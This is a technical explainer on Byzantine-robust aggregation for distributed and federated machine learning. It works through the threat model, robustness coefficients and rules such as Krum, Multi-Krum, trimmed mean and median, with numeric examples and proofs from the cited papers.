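# Byzantine-robust aggregation with an assumed maximum number of dishonest participants

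## Averaging, dishonest participants and the assumed bound

Byzantine-robust aggregation is a family of methods for training one machine-learning model on many machines when some of them may send false results. In ordinary distributed training, a central machine averages the results the others send. A robust method replaces the average with a function that drops or weakens results far from the rest, and the person who sets it up must state beforehand how many contributors may be dishonest. The field takes its name and its assumptions about the attacker from work on fault tolerance in distributed computing. It also draws on robust statistics, which deals with estimating a mean from data that contain arbitrary outliers.

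### One round of training

Training changes a model's weights, a long list of numbers, to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss is a vector whose entries each give the rate at which the loss rises as one weight increases. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights therefore lowers the loss, and training repeats this step many times.

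When one machine is too slow for the job, or when data have to stay on the machines that hold them, several machines share the work. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the usual arrangement, which proceeds in rounds. A server holds the current weights x and sends them to n participants. Each participant computes a gradient on a sample of data and sends this vector back. The server feeds the n vectors into an aggregation rule F, a function that turns n vectors into one, and takes a step:

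new x = x − γ · F(v₁, …, vₙ)

The learning rate γ sets the length of the step, and F is normally the plain average. If a participant sends nothing, the server in this scheme counts its vector as zero. In *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) instead remove the silent participant and adjust the counts, because silence proves a fault when every message has a deadline.

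In federated learning, the training data never leave the participants. In the version that Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) analyse in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, each participant takes several gradient steps on its own data and uploads the resulting weights. The server subtracts the weights it sent out at the start of the round from each upload, aggregates the differences and adds the result to the old weights.

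An "update" can be a gradient, a change in the weights, or the weights themselves. The rules are mathematically the same for each, because a rule receives only n vectors of equal length. Subtracting the same starting weights from every upload doesn't change the distance between any two uploads, so a distance-based rule ranks the uploaded weights and the changes in weights identically.

### What a Byzantine participant may do

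The word "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), a paper by the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. They imagined generals camped with their troops around an enemy city, who can communicate only by messenger and must agree on one plan while traitors among them try to confuse the rest. The generals were originally Albanian, but Lamport later recalled that a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania. Lamport also recalled that the main reason for writing the paper was to give the problem its new name.

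Pease, Shostak and Lamport had already shown, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, that a faulty processor can defeat any traditional three-processor scheme by sending inconsistent information to the others, and that tolerating f such processors takes 3f + 1 in all, or 2f + 1 with digital signatures. With a trusted server, each participant reports to only one recipient, so it can't send different reports to different recipients, though it can still send a false one. Liu and colleagues note that peers without a server can imitate one through a broadcast protocol, provided that fewer than a third of them are Byzantine.

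In machine learning, a Byzantine participant is one that may send any vector. Blanchard and colleagues mention stalled processes and biased data samples as possible causes. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) adds software and hardware bugs, poisoned data, and attackers who control part of the system. The analysis still assumes the worst case. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, which later work largely kept, Byzantine participants can coordinate and have full knowledge of the system, including the aggregation rule and the vectors that honest participants propose. Few real attackers would have all these advantages, but a guarantee that holds against such an opponent also holds against weaker attackers and accidental faults.

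The attacker in this model controls neither the server, which is assumed to be reliable, nor the honest participants, who follow the procedure. If the server's reliability is in doubt, replicating it is a standard remedy. The honest participants' updates still differ from one another because each computes on different examples.

In a small example, seven participants train a model with a single weight, so each update is one number. Five participants are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.3. Their average, the honest mean, is 1.0. The other two are Byzantine and both send 10, so n = 7 and f, the actual number of Byzantine participants, is 2. The plain average of all seven numbers is 25/7, or about 3.57, so the server takes a step more than three and a half times as long as the honest mean would give. If the two had sent −10 instead, the average would have been about −2.14 and the weight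 would have moved in the wrong direction.

### One participant is enough to control an average

Two false updates out of seven sounds like a heavy attack, but Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single one suffices, and that it can do more than disturb the result. Take any fixed weighted average λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ in which no coefficient is zero, and let u be whatever output the attacker would like. Participant n sends

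vₙ = (u − λ₁v₁ − … − λₙ₋₁vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

Multiply by λₙ and add the other terms: everything cancels except u, and the rule returns u exactly.

In the seven-number case, suppose one Byzantine participant has sent 10 and the other wants the average to be −1, the negative of the honest mean. The seven numbers must add up to −7. The first six add up to 15, so the last participant sends −22.

Choosing the coefficients more cleverly does not help. A server might weight participants by how much data they hold, or give newcomers very little weight, but the attacker can offset a small λₙ by sending a larger number. Hiding the other updates from the attacker helps a little, because the attacker can no longer make the average exactly u, but a large enough number still moves the average as far as the attacker likes. Blanchard and colleagues remark that the server could set λₙ to zero if it could detect which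 participant is Byzantine. A useful rule therefore has to be non-linear, with the influence of each update depending on how it compares with something else.

### Distance from the others, and the count it requires

Ordinary outlier detection starts from a sample of normal cases, which the server lacks because the training data stay with the participants and typical gradients change considerably during training. Some defences keep representative examples on the server and score each upload against them. Chen and colleagues point out that this is not always possible, because examples that are good enough may resemble the participants' private data. Allouah and colleagues observe that a server also has no vector it can rely on. An honest peer in a network without a server at least has its own vector to compare with the others.

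The only remaining basis for comparison is the other updates from the same round, so "out of distribution" in this literature effectively means "far from those updates". This is a weaker notion than it sounds, since some of those updates may also be Byzantine.

Blanchard and colleagues show that returning the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others tolerates one Byzantine participant but fails against two. If one of the two in the example sends 100 and the other sends 17.5, the 100 raises the average of all seven numbers to 17.5. The average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the numbers, so the rule returns the other false update, 17.5. Leaving the most distant vectors out of the calculation avoids this problem. Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed instead, does so by scoring each vector only against its nearest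 neighbours, but someone has to specify how many vectors to leave out.

This number is the assumed bound, written f̂, the maximum number of Byzantine participants that the rule is configured to withstand. Minimum diameter averaging is a simple example of a rule that uses it. The server looks at every group of n − f̂ updates, keeps the group whose two most distant members are closest together, and averages it. With f̂ = 2, there are 21 groups of five among the seven numbers. The honest five span 0.5, while any group containing a 10 spans at least 9, so the rule keeps the honest five and returns 1.0. For a hundred participants and f̂ = 10, there are about 17 trillion groups, and Blanchard and colleagues reject the approach because it requires too much computation. Much of the later work aims for a comparable effect with less computation.

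The updates alone do not reveal f. Liu and colleagues note that a system with exactly f Byzantine participants is in general indistinguishable from one with fewer, and a Byzantine participant may behave honestly for any length of time. So f̂ is a guess based on outside knowledge. Chen and colleagues find that a guess below f can leave the error unbounded and that a guess above f reduces accuracy. The definitions below assume f̂ = f.

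### The robustness coefficient

Rules that discard different things need a common measure. Allouah and colleagues supplied the one now in general use, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, sharpened it into a single number per rule. The robustness coefficient κ of a rule F is the largest value that the ratio

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² / [ (1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖² ]

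can take, over all possible inputs x₁, …, xₙ and all sets S containing n − f of them. Here |S| is the size of S, and x̄_S is the average of the updates in S. If S is the set of honest participants, the numerator is the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest mean, and the denominator is the variance of the honest updates. A κ of 1 means that the output never lies further from the honest mean than one standard deviation of the honest updates.

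The clause "all sets S" is needed because the server does not know which updates are honest. In the seven-number case with f = 2, it cannot rule out that the two 10s are honest and that, say, one of the 1.0s and the 1.3 are false, even though the 10s seem more likely to be false. The honest updates would then be 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 10 and 10, with a mean of 4.54 and a variance of 19.9. A rule that returned 1.0 would be off by 3.54, so the ratio of squared error to variance would be 12.5/19.9, or 0.63. Dividing by the variance allows a larger error when the honest updates are scattered and requires the output to be close to their mean when they agree closely.

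The plain average fails this test. It misses the mean of the true honest updates by 2.57, and their variance is 0.028, so the ratio of squared error to variance is already about 236. This ratio grows without limit as the Byzantine participants send larger values, so κ is infinite.

Allouah and colleagues had used a slightly different definition, calling a rule (f, κ)-robust if the ratio never exceeds κ. A rule that satisfies this for one κ therefore satisfies it for every larger one. Bareilles and colleagues object that a user comparing two rules by their published constants may only be comparing the quality of two proofs, and they show that some constants earlier work considered tight were loose. Taking the smallest valid κ removes the ambiguity, but for most rules only upper and lower bounds on that value are known.

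The coefficient κ matters because it also limits the error guarantee for the whole of training. Allouah and colleagues proved, for smooth losses and participants that compute gradients on all their data, that after T rounds the squared length of the gradient of the honest participants' average loss is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T. G² is an upper limit on the variation among honest gradients that comes from participants holding different data. A gradient of zero would mean that no small step improves the model. More rounds shrink only the second term, so a rule with half the κ has half the guaranteed residual error.

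### A limit for every rule

No rule can achieve κ = 0 when f > 0. Allouah and colleagues prove this with a single input in which n − f participants send 0 and f participants send 1.

Suppose first that the participants at 0 are the honest ones. Their variance is zero, so any rule with a finite κ has to return their mean exactly, and the output is 0. Now suppose that the participants at 1 are honest, together with n − 2f of those at 0, and that the remaining f at 0 are Byzantine. The server has received the same n numbers as before, so the rule returns 0 again. But the honest mean is now f/(n − f). The squared error is f²/(n − f)², the variance of the honest updates works out at f(n − 2f)/(n − f)², and dividing one by the other gives

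κ ≥ f / (n − 2f)

With seven participants and f = 2, suppose five send 0 and two send 1. In the second situation, the honest mean is 0.4, the squared error is 0.16 and the variance is 0.24, so κ is at least 2/3. This bound does not depend on how F works, and more computing power would not change it, because F receives the same input in both situations and must return the same output.

The limit rises slowly at first and then very fast as the number of Byzantine participants grows. For a hundred participants, it is 0.125 with ten Byzantine ones, 0.5 with twenty-five, 2 with forty and 24.5 with forty-nine. Dividing the numerator and denominator by n shows that the limit depends only on f/n, so recruiting more participants does not change it if the Byzantine share stays the same. The limit applies to the worst input, and a rule can do better on other inputs. For example, minimum diameter averaging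 returns the honest mean exactly on the numbers 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.3, 10 and 10.

At f = n/2 the denominator reaches zero, and the same construction shows why the guarantee fails. Let six participants send 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, with f = 3. The rule must return 0 if the three at 0 are honest and 1 if the three at 1 are honest, but it receives the same inputs in both cases, so no function can do both. Liu and colleagues prove that once f is n/2 or more, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an output within any fixed distance of the point that minimises the honest participants' total loss, so the limit is not specific to κ. Every rule of this kind therefore assumes an honest majority, which for seven participants means an f̂ of at most 3. The evidence for that majority has to come from somewhere other than the updates.

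## Krum and Multi-Krum: keeping the updates closest to their neighbours

Krum is an aggregation rule that returns the received update whose nearest neighbours lie closest to it. Blanchard and colleagues named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. Multi-Krum, an extension that practitioners tend to prefer, averages several of the updates closest to their neighbours. Both rules score each update separately, so they avoid the search through groups of updates that makes minimum diameter averaging so computationally intensive.

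### From all distances to the nearest ones

Krum fixes a flaw in the rule that picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. That rule picks the update nearest to the plain average, so anyone who controls the average can also control which update is picked.

A lone attacker can't do much with this. Suppose one of seven participants sends a false update at distance D from the honest mean. The average of all seven then lies D/7 from the honest mean but 6D/7 from the false update, so for large D the honest updates are much nearer to the average. The rule can select the false update only if it lies at most 1.4 times as far from the honest mean as the closest honest update does. Two colluders can avoid this limit if one sends a distant update that shifts the average and the other sends an update at the shifted average, as with 100 and 17.5 in the earlier example.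 With f colluders, f − 1 of them can shift the average.

Krum takes away this lever by leaving remote updates out of the score. In each round the server does the following:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update vᵢ, it finds the n − f − 2 nearest other updates and adds up their squared distances from vᵢ. The sum is the score of vᵢ.
3. It returns the update with the lowest score. In a tie, the participant with the lowest number wins.

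The f in step 2 is the assumed maximum number of Byzantine participants, which here equals the actual number. In the example with seven participants and f = 2, each update's score uses the distances to its three nearest neighbours.

| Update | Three nearest others | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.03 |
| 1.0 (each of two) | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.34 |
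| 10 (each of two) | 10, 1.3, 1.0 | 156.69 |

Krum returns 0.9, which misses the honest mean by 0.1. If the colluders send 100 and 17.5 instead, the honest scores stay the same, because neither number is among any honest update's three nearest neighbours. The update 17.5 has a score of about 807, and Krum again returns 0.9.

Computing the pairwise distances takes time proportional to n²d, where d is the number of parameters, and sorting each update's list of distances adds n² log n, for a total of order n²(d + log n). With a hundred participants, the server computes 4,950 distances. Blanchard and colleagues contrast Krum with an earlier method for reaching agreement on vectors, whose computation grows as nᵈ. That may be acceptable for robots meeting in two or three dimensions, but with seven participants and only a hundred parameters it would require roughly 10⁸⁴ operations.

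Krum is still slower than averaging, whose running time grows in proportion to n. *PIRATE* (2019), which proposes running distributed training over a blockchain, warns that the quadratic growth in Krum's running time may limit how far such training can scale.

### How many Byzantine participants Krum can withstand

Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so n must be at least 2f + 3. Of the n − f − 2 neighbours that enter a score, at most f are Byzantine, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest, and the condition ensures that this number is at least one. With f = 2, the smallest n that meets the condition is seven.

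Krum can fail below the limit. Suppose the participant who sent 1.3 is also Byzantine, and all three Byzantine participants now send 10. With f = 3, each score counts only two neighbours. Each 10 has two others at distance zero, so its score is 0, while every honest update scores higher. Krum therefore returns 10, although four of the seven participants are honest.

An honest majority is therefore not quite enough for the original Krum rule, though the difference is small in large groups. With a hundred participants, Krum withstands 48 Byzantine ones, one fewer than an honest majority would permit. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether their condition was the best possible.

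A later variant closes the gap. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, proved a guarantee for a version they call Krum\* that holds for any f below n/2. Their guarantee limits the distance between the output and the honest mean to λ times the largest distance between two honest updates, with

λ = 1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f))

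For seven participants and f = 3, this gives λ = 3. The same range of f applies to the definition that Bareilles and colleagues use, in which the score covers the n − f nearest points, including the update itself. The score therefore includes n − f − 1 other updates, one more than in the first version of the 2017 paper. Bareilles and colleagues treat the two definitions as the same rule, but the extra neighbour can change the result when f is close to n/2. In the example with three 10s, the score of each 10 now includes an honest update, and the nearest one, at 1.0, adds 81. The honest scores are all below 0.1, so the rule returns 0.9.

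### What the 2017 proof guarantees

Krum can still return a false update. If both colluders in the original example send 0.81, their updates are identical and close to the honest update of 0.8. Each scores 0.0082, the lowest of the seven scores, so Krum returns 0.81. This is consistent with the proof, which shows that a false update can be selected only if it is close to honest ones.

In the example, the honest update 0.9 has three honest others at a distance of 0.1, so its score is at most 0.03 whatever the colluders send. A false update can win only if its own score is also 0.03 or less. At least two of its three neighbours are honest, because only one can be the other colluder, so if it wins, its squared distances from those two add up to at most 0.03. A winning false update must therefore lie within about 0.12 of some honest update.

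The general proof must also account for honest updates that have Byzantine neighbours. The winning false update has a score no higher than that of any honest update, but the attacker chooses where an honest update's Byzantine neighbours lie. Each neighbourhood contains n − f − 2 updates, which leaves f + 1 others outside it. At most f of these are Byzantine, so at least one honest update is at least as far away as every neighbour. The distance to a Byzantine neighbour is thus never greater than the distance to some honest update. This bounds the honest update's score by distances between honest updates, which the attacker can't change. Blanchard and colleagues compare the argument to the median of n numbers, which always lies between two honest values when n > 2f.

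To connect this with training, they defined a property called (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. Let g be the true gradient, and let the honest updates be independent draws from one distribution with mean g. The f false updates may take any positions in the list and may depend on the honest ones. An aggregation rule F has the property, for an angle α of at least 0° and less than 90°, if

⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0

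and if the second, third and fourth moments of the output's length (the averages of its square, cube and fourth power) stay within limits that depend only on the same moments of an honest update. E stands for the average over the random samples of data that honest participants draw. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point less than 90° apart. A rule with this property moves the model, on average, in a direction that lowers the loss. The limits on the moments keep occasional very large outputs from undoing the progress. Only the sampling of data is averaged in this definition; the attacker's behaviour remains the worst possible.

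Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum has the property if 2f + 2 < n and

η · √d · σ < ‖g‖, where η² = 2 · [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ]

Here dσ² is the variance of an honest update summed over all d entries, so √d · σ measures how far a typical honest update is from g. The angle α is defined by sin α = η√d · σ/‖g‖.

The noise condition is demanding. With n = 7 and f = 2, η is about 7.3, so the noise has to stay below 14% of the gradient's length. The worked example fails this test if its honest mean of 1.0 stands for the true gradient and the spread of the honest updates, 0.167, for the noise, because the left-hand side is then about 1.23. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Krum's answer of 0.9, although that answer was a good one. Larger batches help because noise falls with the square root of the number of examples per update. Doubling the batch would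 reduce the left-hand side to about 0.87, which satisfies the condition with an α of roughly 60°.

Adding participants doesn't help, because η grows in proportion to n if the Byzantine share stays fixed. For a hundred participants with f = 33, η is about 69, so the noise can be at most 1.5% of the gradient. The method of proof probably accounts for some of this, and Blanchard and colleagues asked whether a smaller factor would be enough.

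Even a generous noise limit would become hard to meet late in training, because the gradient shrinks towards zero as the model approaches a minimum, while the noise from sampling usually does not. The 2017 theorem that the gradient converges to zero almost surely assumes that the noise condition holds at every point. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret the result more modestly, as showing that training reaches a region where the gradient's length is at most η√d · σ and the loss is almost flat. Inside that region, Byzantine participants can use the noise to bias the choice of update.

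Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that much of the field rests on unrealistic assumptions, including this one. They say that practical training often violates these assumptions and that the defences then fail under attack. Their own analysis requires only that the noise be bounded, and participants send running averages of their gradients to bring the honest updates closer together. The other assumption, that all honest updates come from the same distribution, fails whenever participants hold different kinds of data.

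### Averaging more than one update

Krum discards every participant's update but one. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) puts the possible slowdown at a factor of n when nobody is Byzantine, so with a hundred participants Krum could need up to a hundred times as many steps as averaging. A rule that used all n − f honest updates would discard only a fraction f/n of the updates.

Blanchard and colleagues already proposed a remedy, m-Krum, in the first version of their 2017 paper. The server runs Krum, removes the selected update from the list, and repeats this on the rest until it has selected m updates, which it then averages. This multiplies the computation by m, and the proof requires n − m > 2f + 2 because each removal leaves fewer honest updates in the list. With seven participants and f = 2, the proof would not cover a second selection. Blanchard and colleagues also mentioned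 an alternative that needs less computation, in which the server computes the scores once and averages the m updates with the lowest scores, but they did not prove that it is resilient. Bareilles and colleagues define Multi-Krum as this alternative.

In the original example, Multi-Krum with m = 5 drops only the two 10s and returns 1.0, the honest mean. Against the subtler attack in which both colluders send 0.81, it keeps the five updates with the lowest scores (0.81, 0.81, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0) and returns their average, 0.864. This includes both false updates and excludes two honest ones, but the result is still closer to 1.0 than Krum's 0.81.

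The server can keep at most m = n − f updates if it is to exclude every Byzantine participant. With m = 6, the example's average would have to include a 10 and would rise to 2.5. Setting m = n − f makes the most use of the honest participants, but Multi-Krum then depends on the assumed bound twice, in the score and in the number of updates it keeps.

*Supplementary proofs*, a technical report accompanying the 2019 paper on the AggregaThor system, claimed (α, f)-Byzantine resilience for Multi-Krum with m up to n − f − 2. Its argument is that each selected update lies, on average, in a cone around the true gradient, and that an average of vectors in a cone stays in the cone. Bareilles and colleagues nonetheless present their 2026 result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust.

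The written proof has a weak step, because it considers the worst-scoring of the m selected updates but then uses an inequality that holds for the best-scoring one, whose score is no higher than that of any honest update. This may be repairable, since m ≤ n − f − 2 leaves at least two honest updates unselected, and their scores can't be lower than those of the selected updates. The report also gives the formula for η with different denominators in the statement and the proof. In any case, the 2019 claim concerns (α, f)-resilience, with its noise condition, whereas the 2026 proof concerns κ.

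### The 2017 experiments

The first version of the paper contains only theory. The conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, NeurIPS 2017), adds experiments. The published reviews describe the experiments in the submitted draft, which used two small data sets: spambase, with 4,601 examples for spam filtering, and MNIST, with 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The MNIST model was a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network. Honest participants computed each gradient on a mini-batch of only three examples.

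Krum lagged far behind plain averaging when there were no Byzantine participants, but did better when a third of them were Byzantine. The lag is unsurprising with batches of only three examples. With n participants, averaging uses 3n examples per step while Krum uses three, so Krum's steps are much noisier. The draft measured this drawback of resilience by the error at round 500 for various batch sizes.

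Multi-Krum, with m = n − f, did better. According to *PIRATE*, Multi-Krum's error was almost the same with 33% omniscient attackers, who know every other participant's gradient, as with none. Bareilles and colleagues interpret the original plots and several later comparisons by other groups as showing that Multi-Krum is more robust and faster than Krum.

Not all the reviewers of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* were persuaded, and their objections still affect how much the experiments prove. One said the data sets were small enough to train on a single machine, which made the tests closer to a simulation than to a real use of distributed learning. The same reviewer calculated that 500 rounds with batches of 100 amount to 50,000 examples, less than one pass through MNIST, and asked for results closer to convergence. The reviewer also objected to m = n − f because it assumes the server knows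 the number of adversaries, and asked to see other values of m for the same f.

Another reviewer voted against the paper because averaging would remain very competitive at realistic failure rates. On that view, users would accept Krum's loss of accuracy only if they were sure that about a third of the machines were Byzantine. Multi-Krum weakens this objection considerably because it loses much less accuracy when there is no attack. But its good result with 33% Byzantine machines was obtained with the assumed maximum set to exactly the actual number.

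### Bounds without a noise condition

Bareilles and colleagues bounded Krum and Multi-Krum's robustness coefficient κ, the worst ratio of squared error to the variance of the honest updates. Their proof holds for any n vectors, any f below n/2 and any m up to n − f, with no assumption about how the honest updates arise.

The proof starts from the scores, divided here by n − f so that each is a mean squared distance. An honest update's n − f nearest points are, on average, at least as close to it as the n − f honest updates are. The honest updates' average score is therefore at most the mean squared distance between two of them, which equals twice their variance. Multi-Krum selects the m updates with the lowest scores among all updates, so their average score is also at most twice the variance.

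A low score in turn keeps an update near the honest mean. The n − f nearest points of any update include at least n − 2f honest ones, so an update can't be close to its neighbours and far from all honest updates at once. Together these facts give κ ≤ (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f), where (√2 + 1)² is about 5.83. For larger m the bound improves, because at most f of the m selected updates are false and the average dilutes their effect. The full result is

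κ ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · min{ (√2 + 1)², ( √((n − 2f)/m) + √(2f/m) + f/m )² }

For n = 20 and f = 4, this gives Krum a κ of at most about 7.8, slightly below the bound of 8 that Allouah and colleagues proved. Averaging more updates lowers the bound only once m reaches 10, and at m = 16 it is about 4.4. Since the bound on the error remaining after long training is proportional to κ, Multi-Krum's error bound at m = 16 is a little over half of Krum's. When f is a very small fraction of n, the bound on κ starts to improve at an m of about 0.17n.

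Bareilles and colleagues also constructed bad inputs that give lower bounds on κ. The table lists these beside the upper bounds, with m = n − f for Multi-Krum.

| | n = 7, f = 2 | n = 20, f = 4 | n = 100, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.50 to 9.7 | 1.29 to 7.8 | 1.20 to 6.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 2.67 to 7.1 | 1.33 to 4.4 | 0.50 to 2.6 |
| Minimum for any rule | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.125 |

Krum can return only one of the updates it receives, which may be far from the honest participants' mean. Suppose nine of twenty participants send 1 and eleven send 0. Krum returns 0, since the larger group has the lower scores. But the honest participants may be the nine who sent 1 and seven of those who sent 0, with a mean of 0.56. Even with one Byzantine participant in a hundred, Krum's κ is at least 0.98, although the minimum for any rule is about 0.01.

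Multi-Krum has a different weak point. Suppose that of twenty participants, twelve honest ones send 0, four honest ones send −1, and four Byzantine ones send a number just below 1. The Byzantine updates are slightly closer to the zeros than the honest updates at −1 are, so their scores are slightly lower. Multi-Krum with m = 16 therefore keeps the twelve zeros and the four Byzantine updates, discards the four honest updates at −1, and returns about 0.25. The honest mean is −0.25, so the squared error is about 1.33 times the honest variance of 0.1875.

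The ranges for the two rules overlap in all three columns, so these results don't prove that Multi-Krum has the smaller κ. For n = 20 and f = 4, its worst known input is slightly worse than Krum's. The reasons to prefer Multi-Krum are its better upper bound and the experiments. Its true κ may be well below that bound, at least when f is small. With f = 0 and m = n, Multi-Krum is the plain average, which returns the honest mean exactly and so has a κ of 0, but the bound's formula gives 1.

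## Trimmed mean: discarding the extremes of each parameter

Krum and Multi-Krum keep or reject each participant's update as a whole. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean treats every parameter as a separate problem. For each one, the server sorts the n values it received, discards the f̂ largest and the f̂ smallest, and averages the other n − 2f̂. If v(k) is the k-th smallest value, the output for that parameter is

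[ v(f̂ + 1) + v(f̂ + 2) + … + v(n − f̂) ] / (n − 2f̂)

In the seven-number example with f̂ = 2, the server discards 0.8, 0.9 and the two 10s. It averages the remaining 1.0, 1.0 and 1.3 and returns 1.1, while the honest mean is 1.0. Any two false values above 1.3, such as 100 and 17.5, give the same result. If both colluders send −10 instead, the server discards the two −10s, a 1.0 and the 1.3, and returns 0.9. Raising one input never lowers the output, so the result lies between 0.9 and 1.1 whatever the two colluders send.

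### Why surviving values lie within the honest range

If f is no greater than f̂, any false value that survives trimming lies between the smallest and largest honest values for the same parameter. Only other false values can equal or exceed a false value that is larger than every honest value. There are at most f false values in total, so this one is among the f̂ largest values and the server discards it. The same argument applies to a false value smaller than every honest value. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) uses this argument and notes that it needs no limit on the size of the false values.

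The proof requires f ≤ f̂, because a single extra false value could remain after trimming and be arbitrarily large. It also requires n > 2f̂, or no values would be left to average. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) describes the first condition as the trimmed mean's counterpart to Krum's limit on f. With seven participants, the trimmed mean can withstand three Byzantine ones, one more than the original Krum.

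To get this protection, the server must discard some honest data. It discards 2f̂ values per parameter, and at most f of them are false, so at least f̂ are honest. With a hundred participants and f̂ = 33, it averages only 34 values.

The discarded values also come from different participants for different parameters, so *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026) defines the set of trimmed participants separately for each parameter and round. The output therefore may not be a weighted average of the participants' updates. Suppose three honest participants send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and f̂ = 1. Each parameter has the values 0, 0 and 1, so the server keeps a 0 every time and returns (0, 0, 0). The model doesn't change, even though the average of the three updates is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Each entry of the output is within the honest range, but no weighted average of the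 three updates equals (0, 0, 0).

### How the error depends on data and participants

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, asked how accurate a model can be when training data are limited and some participants are Byzantine. In their setting, each of n participants holds N examples, and all honest examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Honest participants compute every gradient on all their examples, which stay the same throughout training. The Byzantine fraction is α = f/n, and the fraction trimmed at each end is β = f̂/n.

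The core of their analysis is a bound for one parameter. Let μ be the true value of its gradient, t the distance between μ and the honest mean, and s the largest distance between μ and any honest value. The sum of the survivors equals the sum of all honest values, minus the discarded honest ones, plus the surviving false ones. At most 2βn honest values drop out, and at most βn false ones survive, each within s of μ. Dividing by the number of survivors gives

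error ≤ (t + 3βs) / (1 − 2β)

In the example, if we take μ to be the honest mean of 1.0, then t is 0 and s is 0.3, so the bound is 0.6. The actual error was 0.1.

To turn this into a rate, Yin and colleagues need s to be small, which requires that extreme gradients be rare. They assume that the derivative of the loss for each parameter is v-sub-exponential: for |λ| < 1/v, the average of e^(λ(X − E X)) is at most e^(v²λ²/2). Large deviations are then exponentially rare, and v sets their scale. They also assume a smooth loss and α ≤ β ≤ ½ − ε for some ε > 0. For a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards by at least a fixed amount m in every direction, they prove that after T rounds, with high probability,

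‖x_T − x\*‖ ≤ (1 − m/(L + m))ᵀ · ‖x₀ − x\*‖ + (2/m) · Δ

Δ is of order (v·d/ε) · ( β/√N + 1/√(nN) ), times the square root of a logarithm

Here x_T is the vector of weights after T rounds, x₀ is the starting point and x\* is the minimiser of the expected loss over the whole distribution. L bounds how fast the gradient can change, and d is the number of parameters. The first term shrinks with every round, but the second remains however long training lasts. For non-convex losses, such as those of most neural networks, the corresponding theorem guarantees only that the gradient's length falls to √2·Δ or below in at least one round.

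With a hundred participants, 10,000 examples each and f̂ = 10, the two parts of Δ, β/√N and 1/√(nN), are both 0.001. Quadrupling the number of participants while trimming the same fraction halves only the second part. Quadrupling the examples per participant halves both, because honest updates then agree more closely and the attacker can shift the trimmed mean less.

Yin and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do much better in these respects. When estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution, every method has a constant probability of an error of order α/√N + √(d/(nN)). The first term arises because each participant's average has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√N. Shifting the true mean by a fraction α of this standard deviation changes what the server should expect from only about a fraction α of the participants, and the Byzantine ones can hide the difference. The proof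 assumes that each participant is Byzantine independently with probability α, which differs slightly from fixing their number at f.

If β is a constant multiple of α, the upper and lower bounds match in α, n and N but not in d, because only the upper bound multiplies the Byzantine term by d. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their dependence on dimension may not be the best possible. Coordinate-wise rules can't avoid some of this dependence, because an error of size b in every parameter adds up to a distance of b√d. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) considers noise whose variance is at most σ² in any direction. Without further assumptions, coordinate-wise rules then have an unavoidable error of order σ√(αd), compared with σ√α for the best methods, a ratio of 1,000 for a million parameters.

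In *Phocas* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018), the bound needs no sub-exponential assumption and doesn't mention d. For independent honest updates with total variance V, it limits the trimmed mean's expected squared error to

2(f̂ + 1)(n − f)/(n − f̂ − f)² · V

For 100 participants with f = f̂ = 10, this is 0.31V. The dimension still matters, because V is the sum of the variances of all d parameters and can be as large as dσ².

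### Two medians that need no assumed bound

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter, which is 1.0 in the example. For an odd n, it equals the trimmed mean with f̂ at its maximum of (n − 1)/2. The server doesn't have to supply f̂ because the median always discards as much as possible. The guarantee still requires an honest majority. If four of the seven participants are dishonest and send 10, the median is 10.

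Yin and colleagues prove an error of order α/√N + 1/√(nN) + 1/N for the median, leaving out d and other factors. They assume bounded variance and bounded absolute skewness (the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation), a weaker condition than the sub-exponential one for the trimmed mean. The 1/N term arises because the mean and median of a lopsided distribution differ. For example, the numbers 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 have a median of 0 and a mean of 0.4. Averaging over more examples makes the updates more symmetric, so this term shrinks and matters mainly when there are more participants than examples per participant.

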